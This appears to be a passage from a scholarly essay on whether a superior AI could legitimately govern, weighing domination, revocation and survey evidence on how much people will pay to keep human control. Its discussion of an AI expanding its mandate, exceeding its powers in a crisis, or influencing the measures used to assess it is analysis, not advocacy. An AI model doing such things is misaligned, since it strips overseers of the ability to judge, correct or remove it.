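Better judgment bears on the second claim. Steingrüber and Baum argue that because reasonable people disagree about morality, nobody can show that an AI's norms are correct. They think that if people could be certain of this, their certainty would justify imposing the norms. An AI's superior moral judgment wouldn't by itself provide that certainty, because people would have to know that the AI is right, and they can't check moral judgments against results.

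The AI could instead follow a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the action that does best overall. It would probably apply this rule more consistently than a committee of experts would, but people would still have to be satisfied with the weights.

### Equality among the ruled

Two other philosophers, Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny, base the case for democracy on how citizens stand in relation to one another. Christiano thinks that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can see. Human beings are fallible and favour their own interests without noticing, so a resident ruled by her wiser neighbours would have reason to suspect that her interests counted for less than theirs. Equal votes give her a kind of equality she can check.

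An AI has no house in the nice part of town, and if it makes all the decisions, no resident has a say, so nobody is placed above anybody else. It therefore escapes the suspicion that would fall on the neighbours. Rule by an AI may still not satisfy Christiano, though. Rost notes that people might be unable to tell whether a far more capable AI was treating them as equals, even if it was. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) makes a similar point against replacing elections with an AI that works out what people want. When each person has one vote, anyone can see that the votes count equally, but an AI weighs what people have told it in ways that are hard to interpret. Better tools for inspecting AI systems could weaken this objection.

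Kolodny's central idea is that people have a claim against being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. Pettit (2026) compares this idea with his own in *Domination and Subordination*. Kolodny holds that only an individual human being can be someone's superior, and that it is "a kind of category mistake" to say that a person ranks below a collective body. Citizens can still be subordinate to the officials who make the state's decisions, because the state is made up of other people.

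Kolodny was writing about states and corporations, but his reasoning seems to apply to an AI that isn't a person. The residents wouldn't be its inferiors, although they might be the inferiors of the engineers who can change its instructions. If the engineers also lost control of the AI, the residents would no longer have superiors to complain about, but few of them would be reassured. Being ruled by a power that nobody can check must therefore be objectionable for some reason besides inferiority to other people. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable too, but he considers inferiority the more important complaint. For an AI ruler, subjection is probably the more important one.

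### A master who means well

Pettit's own theory is about that kind of power. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome and contrasts the free person with the slave. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this condition domination. In his earlier work, he said that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. Laws interfere with people, but they need not dominate anyone if citizens can effectively contest them.

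*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers have responded by trying to make AI friendly. Sparrow thinks their success would not solve the main problem, because we would still be pets even if our owner were kind.

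Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid being a master. It might interfere only for people's good, but it would still be a dictator. It might first ask people what they want and listen to their arguments. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to check it and ultimately overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, people would stay free only as long as the AI wanted them to.

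Sparrow argues that an AI dominates people if it could harm them should it want to, even if its designers could guarantee that it never would. For people to be free, the AI must be unable to harm them, presumably because its design makes it incapable of ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with that limit would count as a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake it had made about what is good for people.

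Sparrow's last argument uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who survived only because an AI let them would have good reason to keep it happy. In his 2026 paper, Pettit stresses that the test depends on whether people have such a reason, regardless of how they feel, so residents who had grown fond of their AI could still fail it.

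Kolodny objects that on Pettit's theory almost everyone dominates a person, since any group of strangers might band together and attack her. Pettit answers that domination requires an actual agent that is able to interfere. The possibility that such an agent will come to exist is only a risk of domination, and how worrying it is depends on how likely it is. By this standard, an AI that only forecasts floods doesn't dominate the city just because the council might one day put it in charge of the police. It would begin to dominate the residents when it could interfere in their basic choices and nobody could stop it. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on the factual premise that a superintelligence would have such power whatever people did. If engineers could build a very capable system that people could reliably stop, it would not dominate them, even if its judgment were better than theirs.

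### Luck's comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we don't need to estimate how likely we are to get one.

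Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives perfect goodness. Like the friendly AI, God means well but can't be overthrown or met as an equal. God is also unable to want anything immoral, yet people usually still consider God an agent, which counts against Sparrow's doubt that an AI with fixed motives would be one. Every reason for saying that a friendly AI would dominate us seems to apply to God as well. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, so those who hope otherwise must reject one of its premises.

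Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be as free as possible. He thinks we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much as we can have alongside a dominator that interferes only when that is right. He describes two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In one, the AI can't act against human interests and the attack goes ahead. In the other it can, and it prevents the attack. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives, because without it the children would lose care and intimacy that matter more.

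The story of the two futures shows that somebody should have stopped humanity, but not that people have to give up any freedom republicans want to protect. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens people's basic liberties, which have to be choices that everyone can enjoy at the same time. Wiping out another civilisation can't be one of them, assuming its members count. An AI that could only prevent such attacks would therefore leave basic liberties intact, but the one in the story could do almost anything. Luck could fairly reply that when humanity as a whole is the wrongdoer, only something beyond humanity's control can intervene. That is a reason to want a very powerful guardian in an extreme case, but it doesn't apply to ordinary decisions such as setting a city's budget.

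The comparison with God is weaker because the conception of God that Luck uses includes goodness, while an AI's friendliness would depend on engineering and people would have to judge it on evidence. Luck agrees that this is the real question and isn't confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent. The comparison with parents is also limited, because parents' power ends when their children grow up.

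Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, and Luck allows that domination reduces freedom. Both accept that people would lose something under a friendly AI that nobody could control, but they disagree about how much the loss matters compared with the AI's benefits. Pettit's definition of freedom can't be used to settle that disagreement. To conclude that nobody should want such an AI, Sparrow also needs the premise that none of its benefits would be worth the loss, which he asserts more than he argues for.

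### When the ruled cannot follow the ruler

Rost's objection is about understanding as well as power. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that the minds of rulers and ruled are roughly equal. Nobody has had to defend this assumption, because it has always been true.

Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate, such as monitoring catastrophic risks, while existing governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which lapses unless they periodically renew it, and the AI is at least trying to do its job. Rost finds that this arrangement still fails structurally on four of the six conditions he considers. It is a single point of failure, and its mandate tends to grow, but better institutions might fix both problems, for example by having several AIs check one another and courts enforce the limits.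 The other two failures concern legitimacy and non-domination, and Rost thinks they require political theory that doesn't exist yet.

His most useful observation is that checks on a ruler can fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace him, so the other checks still work when one is weak. But all these checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance. If overseers can't judge an AI's performance, its explanations mean little to them, they don't know what to ask, and they have no good grounds for replacing it.

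This undermines the idea that people could defer to a superior AI conditionally. On Raz's account, people can follow an authority whose reasoning they can't reconstruct, so the city's residents might resolve to follow the AI for as long as its record stays good. To enforce that condition, they would have to compare their city with what it would have been like without the AI. But the AI would be constantly changing the city, and Rost adds that it could foresee and influence the measures they used to assess it. The residents might still call their deference conditional long after they could no longer tell whether the condition was met.

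How bad this is depends on whether the AI's reasoning is what Rost calls *opaque*, meaning that people lack the tools to inspect it, or *incomprehensible*, meaning that they couldn't follow it even with full access. Better tools can fix only opacity. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't. However, people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed grid is correct, and residents can see whether their streets flooded. An AI might also reach a plan through reasoning that nobody can follow and still defend it with reasons that people understand. Checking helps least when results take decades to appear or when people disagree about what would count as success.

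Rost also requires a proposal to meet all six conditions, and he admits that existing institutions don't fully meet them. His analysis gives people a good reason to limit an AI's mandate to matters where they can judge the results, as he suggests, but it doesn't rule out a superior AI having legitimate authority.

### Authorisation, contestation and revocation

If better judgment isn't enough to give the city's AI a right to decide, the people it decides for could give it one. They would have to authorise it, and be able to contest what it does and take its power back.

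Authorisation means that residents, or representatives they elected, choose to give the AI its power through a procedure in which they count equally. An AI can't skip this step by predicting how they would vote. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews one voter and decides from that who should run the country. They argue that a people has no collective will independent of the procedures that express it. If so, even an excellent forecast of the residents' votes would leave out the arguments that might have changed their minds. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion to inform political decisions, but not to make binding ones.

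Pettit's account of how a state can avoid dominating its citizens helps explain what contestation involves. The state must lack three powers. The first is the power to keep people from leaving. Being free to leave a city run by an AI would do little for its residents if every other city used the same AI, which is one reason to want a variety of systems, as Steingrüber and Baum do. The second is the power to treat like cases differently. An AI might do better than human officials here, and auditors could check by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in, say, the applicant's ethnicity. The third is the power to impose general laws regardless of what citizens think. Elections, courts, a free press and protest guard against this, and an AI's impartiality can't replace them.

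Pettit's standard for such a system is his "tough-luck test". A resident who finds a prison going up behind her house should have good reason to think that she was merely unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on anyone's ill will or indifference towards her. Popular control has to be strong enough, and shared equally enough, to give her that reason. An AI wouldn't pass the test just by having no grudges, because a resident who had only its good character to rely on would be in the same position as the slave with the kind master.

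To contest a decision, people also need to know how it was made and who is responsible for it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this "scrutability" and is more hopeful about it than Rost. He argues that AI could help courts and the public search large records and find the assumptions a decision depends on. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them classed as high-impact. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and go through a new legal process whenever an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. In the city, a new model would then not automatically inherit its predecessor's authority.

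Revocation has to be possible in practice. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. A superintelligence might face none of these restraints.

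The power to revoke also raises the question of who checks the people who hold it. Kolodny argues that if the people can check the state, then the people as a body dominate each individual. Pettit replies that they can act together only through a few ready-made plans, such as elections. Drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together. Similarly, AI overseers could be designed to act only in limited ways. A second AI that can only stop the first and return the matter to the council has less scope for domination than one that can substitute its own decisions. But even limited powers can allow domination. Pettit notes that lifesavers with a short list of duties would dominate swimmers if they could decide as they pleased who was fit to swim. Someone must therefore be able to overrule the second AI too.

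An instrumentalist will object, correctly, that under these conditions residents will sometimes overrule a good decision and some of them will suffer for it. But better judgment still matters, because it is an excellent reason for the residents to grant an AI authority, even though the AI's right to decide comes from the grant.

### Consenting to give up control for good

Suppose 90% of residents vote to put the AI in charge permanently and to dismantle every means of removing it. People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves, as Odysseus did, and an irrevocable handover could in principle have better results than a revocable one. In the earlier two-period example, the power to revoke was worth 5d − 9g, where d is the chance that people detect a bad system and g is the chance that they mistakenly withdraw a good one. If they always detect a bad system, a permanent handover does better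 only when they would withdraw a good one more than 56% of the time. If they detect a bad system half the time, that threshold falls to 28%. So the instrumental case for permanence requires people to be very poor judges of when to withdraw a system, or the power to withdraw it to be dangerous in itself, perhaps because an enemy could seize that power.

Thomas Hobbes made an argument of this second kind in the seventeenth century. He thought that subjects could not take back the power they had given a sovereign, because a right to do so would return them to the disorder they were escaping. How persuasive that is depends on how bad the disorder would be. John Stuart Mill took the other side in *On Liberty*, arguing that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, which can't justify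 a choice to give up that freedom entirely.

A vote also can't provide the consent of everyone it binds. The 10% who voted against the handover didn't agree to it, and neither did anyone born afterwards. Constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them, but later generations can amend a constitution. People do make irreversible choices for their descendants, such as flooding a valley to make a reservoir, but that kind of choice doesn't place the descendants under a ruler.

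Even those who voted in favour would be dominated afterwards. Pettit gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking about politics. She depends on his will even if he never uses that power, and even if she accepted the job gladly. Agreeing to a permanent arrangement gives a person control over whether it begins, but not over how it continues.

Sparrow concedes that people might still be right to accept permanent rule by an AI in a desperate enough situation. If an AI with unchecked power were the only alternative to extinction, refusing it would be absurd. The threat of extinction would give people a strong reason to submit, and probably a reason to keep submitting while the danger lasted. But it is much harder to see how it could give the AI a right to rule their grandchildren once the danger had passed.

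A city might also permanently lose control to an AI without ever voting to give it up, even if a majority supported each expansion of the AI's mandate. Rost describes three ways the mandate could grow. Legislators might hand over one area after another because the AI did well with the last. The AI might exceed its powers in a crisis, and people would be likely to approve afterwards if it succeeded. And any mandate is hard to confine to one area, since housing affects transport and transport affects health.

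Advisory limits are a weak defence against this. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the EU objected that a proposed regulation on collective action exceeded the EU's proper role. The rules allowed the European Commission to proceed anyway, and when it withdrew the proposal, it said the reason was a lack of support from governments. Regular renewal votes are a stronger defence because the AI's mandate ends if a vote fails, but this depends on the city still employing people who know how to write a budget.

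## What people will give up to keep humans in control

If an AI makes better decisions than people do, people who keep control give up accuracy, money or time. Their exchange rate is how much of one good, such as accuracy, they will give up for a unit of another, such as human control. Researchers have measured such rates in laboratory experiments, where people lose real money by holding on to a decision, and in surveys that ask people to choose between versions of a public service.

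### Paying to keep a decision

People often refuse to delegate a decision because they expect better results from making it themselves, so a refusal doesn't show that they value control itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) describes a way to subtract the value of the expected results from the value people place on keeping a decision.

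In their experiment, a "principal" has the right to run a project and can hand that right to an "agent". Whoever runs the project chooses between a version that is better for the principal and one that is better for the agent, and pays for a chance of success. The cost rises with the square of that chance. In one of the ten games, success earns the principal 220 points with her preferred version and 190 with the agent's, while failure earns her 100. A 60% chance of success costs 36 points.

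The principal names the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent take over a project. The agent has separately chosen a chance of success, which she can't see, and he gets the project if his choice is at least as high as her minimum. She does best by naming the chance at which she would be equally happy to keep the project or hand it over. If she sets her minimum higher, she might keep a project she would rather hand over, and setting it lower risks the opposite mistake.

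If she runs the project herself, she earns the most with a 60% chance of success, averaging 136 points after costs. She would also average 136 if the agent ran it with a 40% chance, because he would then pay the costs. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should therefore hand the project over at 40%. If she holds out for 50%, which would earn her an average of 145, control appears to be worth 9 points to her.

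But she might have other reasons for her minimum, such as her attitude to risk or a wish to help the agent. In the second part of the experiment, the principal therefore sees the same payoffs as plain lotteries, with no mention of projects or agents. The "control lottery" gives her a 60% chance of 184 points and otherwise 64, the same as when she runs the project. The "delegation lottery" gives her a 50% chance of 190 points and otherwise 100, the same as when the agent just meets her minimum. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have earned. She sees all 20 lotteries in random order without these names, and nobody tells her that they come from her own choices.

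For each lottery, she states its certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. The payment rules make it in her interest to answer honestly. Suppose she says 130 points for the control lottery and 150 for the delegation lottery. In the first part, she was indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over on these terms. With the decision right removed, she values the payoffs from handing over 20 points more, so the right itself must have been worth 20 points to her. Her attitudes to risk and to the other person's earnings affect both parts equally, so they can't explain the gap.

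The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average than the control lotteries. The premium was positive for 83% of them and, on average, in all ten games. Average earnings from the delegation lotteries were only 7.1% higher, which is closer to the money people actually gave up. The 16.7% also reflects how they valued the risks.

Five of the games repeated the other five with every payoff doubled, and the premium roughly doubled too, so people seemed to give up a share of the stakes rather than a fixed amount. The premium was also larger when the two players' interests were closer, which is surprising if people mainly want power over those who disagree with them. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making decisions that are also good for someone else.

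Neither a general fear of losses nor a belief that their involvement brought luck seems to explain why principals kept control. Principals who were more averse to losses didn't have larger premiums, and 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs. They apparently paid to make the choice themselves, not merely to take part in the procedure.

### Individuals and teams

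Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found a premium of 17.0%, almost exactly the Zurich figure. They also ran it with 30 teams of two, who had to agree on every choice and could discuss it by chat. They expected a lower premium from the teams because earlier research had suggested that teams care more about payoffs than individuals do, but the teams' average was 17.6%.

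In 21 of the teams behind that average, both members were content with how the team had made its decisions, and the premium was only 8.6%. In the other nine, at least one member reported feeling excluded or giving up at some point, and the premium was 38.7%. Similarly, a divided hospital board might keep control of a task it could hand to an AI, for reasons unrelated to the AI or the patients.

However, nine teams is a small sample, and the researchers sorted the teams by what members said after the experiment. Buffat and colleagues (2023) call this part of their analysis exploratory. It doesn't show that conflict makes people value control more, because some other difference between the teams could have caused both the conflict and the higher premium.

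### Handing over to a computer program

A principal who keeps a decision instead of delegating it to another person, the agent, avoids being subject to the agent's choices, gains power over the agent's earnings and can carry out her own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing who the agent was, in experiments with 274 principals in France and Japan.

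Some principals faced a human agent, as in Zurich. Others faced a computer program and no other person, which left only the motive the researchers call self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. In a third version, the program made the agent's choices, but a human received the agent's earnings. Here a principal could also want power over the human's earnings, but not independence from the human's choices, because the human made none. The researchers measured the desire for power as the premium in this third version minus the premium with the program alone, and the desire for independence as the premium with a human agent minus the premium in the third version.

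Self-reliance was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan, and it was the only motive with a clearly positive value. The estimates for power were 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan, and those for independence were −1.1 and −12.1. None of these four estimates differed from zero at the 5% level. Each version had only 41 to 58 principals per country, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment with a different design in which independence did matter.

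These results suggest that people will pay to keep a decision from a machine even when no other person is involved. But the program was nothing like a capable AI, since it chose its chance of success at random and always picked the version of the project that was better for the agent. An experimenter could use the same method with an AI that participants knew to be more competent than themselves. Participants would name the lowest success rate at which they would let the AI decide, and later value the same payoffs as plain lotteries. The premium they place on keeping control might shrink if they found it easier to defer to a competent delegate, or grow if being outclassed made them more attached to deciding.

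If people pay a premium to carry out their own decisions, that premium is little evidence of how much they value oversight by officials, where somebody else decides. Researchers have to ask about public services to find out what people pay for control by somebody else.

### Choosing between public services

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents compared pairs of systems for processing work visas or residents' parking permits and chose one from each pair. Every system used an algorithm, but other features varied at random, including accuracy, cost, whether applicants could appeal and how much of the decision an administrator made. Because respondents had to choose between whole systems, they had to weigh these features against each other.

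For visas, respondents were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which an administrator made 75% of the decision than one that left it all to the algorithm. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% made them 18 points more likely to choose a system, and raising the cost from £10 to £1,000 made them 20 points less likely. More human involvement made a system seem slightly fairer for visas and had no measurable effect on perceived fairness for parking permits.

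A right of appeal was more popular. Removing it lowered support by 9 points for visas and by 11 or 12 for parking permits. Appeals can also correct mistakes, so these drops don't measure only how much people value control. But they suggest respondents cared more about whether an applicant could challenge a decision than about how much of it an official had made.

Respondents didn't always want more human involvement. When a council allocated parking permits by need and caring responsibilities, which gave officials wide discretion, the most popular system left only 25% of the decision to an administrator. The statistical evidence for that preference is weak, but it makes sense if people worry that discretion allows favouritism.

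### Computing an exchange rate

Survey results like these let us compare two features by how much each changes the chance that respondents choose a system. In the visa task, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% increased that chance by 8 percentage points, or 0.8 points for each point of accuracy. Giving an administrator 75% of the decision increased it by 4 points, the same as adding 5 points of accuracy (4 ÷ 0.8).

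The same calculation for all three tasks in the survey by Horvath and colleagues gives:

| Task | 90% accuracy instead of 80% | 75% human involvement instead of none | Exchange rate in accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work visas | +8 | +4 | 5 |
| Parking permits, little discretion | +7 | +3 | 4.3 |
| Parking permits, wide discretion | +4 | +1 | 2.5 |

The two middle columns show changes in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points. The last rate means little, because the effect of human involvement in that task was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the visa figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, allowing for sampling error in both estimates. An algorithm deciding 10,000 visa applications alone would make 200 more mistakes if its accuracy fell by 2 points, and 800 more if it fell by 8.

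The monetary value of human involvement can depend heavily on the range of costs used to calculate it. Raising the cost of a visa application from £10 to £100 lowered support by 8 points, so the 4 points of support gained from human involvement were worth about £45. But raising the cost from £100 to £1,000 lowered support by only another 12 points, so over that range the same 4 points were worth £300. It is also unclear whose money this is, since the paper describes the cost as the applicant's in its list of features and as the government's in its sample question.

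An average rate can also hide large differences between people. Among respondents who were reluctant to use technology, support for the visa system rose from 47% with no human involvement to 54% with the most human involvement, while those who readily used technology showed no clear preference. A small group with very strong feelings can outweigh a majority that mildly prefers the opposite, so an exchange rate of 5 doesn't mean that most people would accept a trade at that rate.

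### Transparency, consultation and missed cancers

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two similar studies with more than 3,000 people in Germany. The algorithms predicted burglaries or skin cancer, and respondents could choose to have no algorithm. The algorithms differed in cost, the share of burglaries or cancers they detected, who could inspect them, and whether the people concerned had a say in their design or use. Inspection and having a say are ways of controlling an algorithm before it runs, whereas the British survey varied how much of each decision an administrator made.

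In the first study, each extra percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15 to a system's estimated appeal. Letting the police see how the algorithm worked added as much appeal as predicting another 4.5 percentage points of burglaries. When an algorithm predicted 10% of burglaries, respondents already preferred it to having no algorithm, even with no transparency and no consultation. The paper concludes that people readily trade away transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

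Whether the gains are small depends on the starting point. The burglary systems predicted between 5% and 15% of burglaries, so a system that went from 5% to 9.5% would nearly double the number it predicted. For skin cancer, where the systems detected between 85% and 95% of cases, transparency was worth more than 6 percentage points. If detection rose from 85% to 91%, the number of missed cancers would fall from 15 in 100 to 9, which is a lot to give up for transparency. However, the materials told people that inspection could reveal hidden bias, so they may have valued transparency because they expected it to improve results.

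In the first study, asking stakeholders for their opinions and requiring their consent to the algorithm's use also made no clear difference relative to each other. On most accounts of legitimacy, these are very different powers, because people who are only consulted can't stop the algorithm from being used. Respondents may not have noticed the difference in a short description, or they may care more about stakeholders being heard than about their having a veto.

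### Doubts about the AI

Respondents may prefer human involvement purely for its results if they think people make better decisions than an algorithm. This could explain the British survey's findings, because the survey gave only the algorithm's accuracy. Someone who assumed that visa officers were right 95% of the time would want them to replace an algorithm that was right 80% of the time, even if she placed no value on human control.

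The survey provides a partial test of this. If people wanted administrators involved to correct mistakes, they should have valued human involvement less when the algorithm was more accurate. In the visa task, the effect of human involvement was 2 points smaller when the algorithm was 99% accurate than when it was 80% accurate, but the margin of error was about ±4 points. The overall effect of human involvement was only 4 points, so the data fit almost any mixture of the two motives.

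People may also give up more accuracy for human control when they can't see how many mistakes they are accepting. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) contrasts two earlier studies of medical diagnosis. In one, accuracy mattered most to respondents. In the other, human involvement and explanations mattered more, but that study described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a doctor.

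Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets out a design that avoids some of these problems. The protocol, which reports no results, describes a survey of about 2,200 UK adults on tools that help social workers decide which reports about children need further investigation. Respondents are told that, out of every 100 referred children, social workers without a tool wrongly close the cases of 10 who are at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. They are then told how many of each mistake a tool would prevent. This gives them less reason to guess how accurate social workers are and lets them weigh missing a child at risk differently from investigating a safe one.

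The protocol also directly varies how much control the social worker has. In some versions the tool only recommends a decision, while in others it makes a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it. If people still gave up accuracy to have the social worker decide, doubts about the tool's stated error rates would be a less likely explanation. But people could still disbelieve the figures, or expect the tool to fail in ways the figures don't cover.

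### From a few francs to a civilisation

Laboratory choices involve small amounts of real money. Ferreira and colleagues calculate that the Swiss principals' premium averaged 27 points, worth about 1.60 Swiss francs. The premium rose in proportion when the stakes doubled, but even the doubled stakes were tiny compared with those of decisions about a country's economy or humanity's future. In such decisions, people might give up a much larger share of what is at stake to stay in control, or hardly any if an AI could cure most diseases.

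The kind of control also changes. A principal who hands over a project loses one decision for a few minutes and faces a new one in the next round, while someone who hands over a government to an AI may lose the power to make any later decision, including the decision to take control back. Multiplying what people would give up to keep one decision therefore doesn't show what they would give up to keep all of them, much as a person who sells an hour of her time for £20 wouldn't sell the rest of her life at the same rate.

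Surveys can describe much larger stakes, but respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people consistently overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices, perhaps especially for public goods. In the visa survey, the consequences would also fall mostly on other people, because British residents were choosing how the government should treat foreign applicants. An applicant who risked a wrongful refusal might value an official's involvement much more or much less than those residents did.

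### Wanting control and having reason to want it

Economists and philosophers also use "intrinsic value" differently. In the Zurich experiment, it means any value a decision right has beyond the payoffs. That could include the pleasure of deciding, pride in a success or relief at not depending on anyone. These are effects of having control, so they count as instrumental value under the fixed-outcomes test, which holds all effects constant. A premium of 16.7% could therefore exist even if control had no value for its own sake.

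Asking people about choices they won't make themselves can reduce the role of such feelings. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) had 4,902 people in 10 countries compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom of choice. They couldn't have been anticipating the pleasure of choosing for themselves, so this is better evidence that people believe freedom matters for its own sake.

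A widespread belief can still be mistaken. Most of the same participants used rules based on the size of a set of options to judge how much freedom it offered. These rules are similar to Pattanaik and Xu's ranking by number of options, which does not depend on how much the options differ.

People's unwillingness to give up much for control doesn't show that control lacks value. People who have never had much say in their lives may not miss it, and people who have relied on a good AI for years may stop wanting to overrule it. Surveys of these people might find that they would give up almost nothing to keep humans in control. On Pettit's account of domination, not minding a lack of control would not make them freer.

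## Combining both values in one AI risk decision

A hospital or city that has to decide whether to keep a human check on an AI system can't weigh error-catching in one meeting and self-government in another. The simplest way to combine them is to put a number on the intrinsic value and add it to the reviewer formula. Let v be the intrinsic value of the check per action, in the same units as the gains and losses. People should then keep the check if

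pLh − (1 − p)Gf + v > c

As before, p is the chance that an action is bad. L is the loss from a bad action, and G is the gain from a good one. The overseer has a chance h of stopping a bad action and a chance f of stopping a good one, and c is the cost of a review.

In the worked example, the overseer's correction value fell from 3.1 to −0.59 when a better AI replaced the original one. With the better AI, she is worth having only if v is at least 0.59 plus the cost of a review. If a review costs 0.5, v must be at least 1.09, about 11% of the gain from a good action.

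This separates two disagreements that people often confuse. Two hospital managers who disagree about how many errors the overseer catches can settle the question by counting them. If they agree on the error rates but still disagree about keeping her, they must differ about v, which testing can't settle. v can also be negative. For example, someone claiming benefits in a small town might prefer a machine to an official who knows her family.

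Adding v also assumes that v doesn't depend on how useful the overseer is. If, as Korsgaard allows, people value a check for its own sake only while it is useful, v drops to zero when the correction value turns negative. Such a value could still change a close decision. A check with a correction value of 0.3 and a cost of 0.5 would be worth keeping if v were 0.4. But it couldn't justify keeping the overseer at −0.59, so keeping her would require an intrinsic value that remains even when she does more harm than good.

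### Why the price rises as AI improves

With the error rates and payoffs of the worked example, the overseer's correction value is 41p − 1. When this is negative, keeping her means accepting a loss of 1 − 41p, before paying for her time. The loss is 0.59 when one action in 100 is bad, 0.96 when one in 1,000 is bad, and 1 when the AI is perfect. There is still a loss with a perfect AI because she stops one good action in ten and has no bad actions to catch.

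That ceiling of 1 holds only while the AI does the same work, and a better AI will probably do more valuable work. If a good action gains 100 and a bad one loses 500, the net loss from oversight at an error rate of 1% is 5.9 instead of 0.59. The AI may also work much faster than the person checking it, so each review delays more work.

The intrinsic value might rise as well. In the Zurich experiment, people gave up roughly twice as much for control when the stakes doubled. If v grows in proportion to the stakes, it rises as fast as the value of the work, but there is no obvious reason for it to rise just because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

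People can reduce the value lost to oversight by using the veto less. An overseer who stops one good action in 1,000 loses about 0.01 per action, even if she never catches an error. If control matters because it keeps people from living at another's mercy, most of its value comes from having the power rather than from using it often. Keeping a veto but seldom using it could then preserve much of the intrinsic value with little loss. But people may forget how to use it, or managers may discourage its use, as some did in the Polish employment service.

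### Valuing a veto or a system of government

It matters a lot whether v belongs to each decision or to the whole arrangement people live under. Suppose a city's AI makes 100,000 decisions a year, and residents value governing themselves at 50,000 units a year. If an official could veto every decision, the city would lose 59,000 units a year through worse decisions and another 100,000 through reviews, assuming each review takes 1 unit. The city could instead audit one decision in 100 and hold a yearly vote on whether to keep the AI. If the vote takes 5,000 units, the audits and vote together take 6,000.

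If both arrangements leave residents governing themselves, each gets the full 50,000. The net value is then 44,000 a year for audits and a vote, and −109,000 for the official's veto. To justify the veto, its supporters would have to show that it gives residents self-government worth 153,000 units more than the vote provides. They could reach that figure by multiplying a small v by 100,000 decisions, but this assumes that residents become more self-governing each time an official approves a parking permit they never hear about.

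Caputo gives a reason to concentrate v on decisions that trade one value against another. He thinks that truly aligning AI with the public good would make overseeing its decisions less necessary and less of a burden on society. But he argues that tradeoffs between values require democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable. An AI that settles them alone risks "values laundering", or hiding a choice about values behind apparent neutrality. He would have the AI clarify what people are deciding and leave the decision to them. For the city, that puts most of v on questions such as whether nurseries matter more than care homes, and very little on individual permits.

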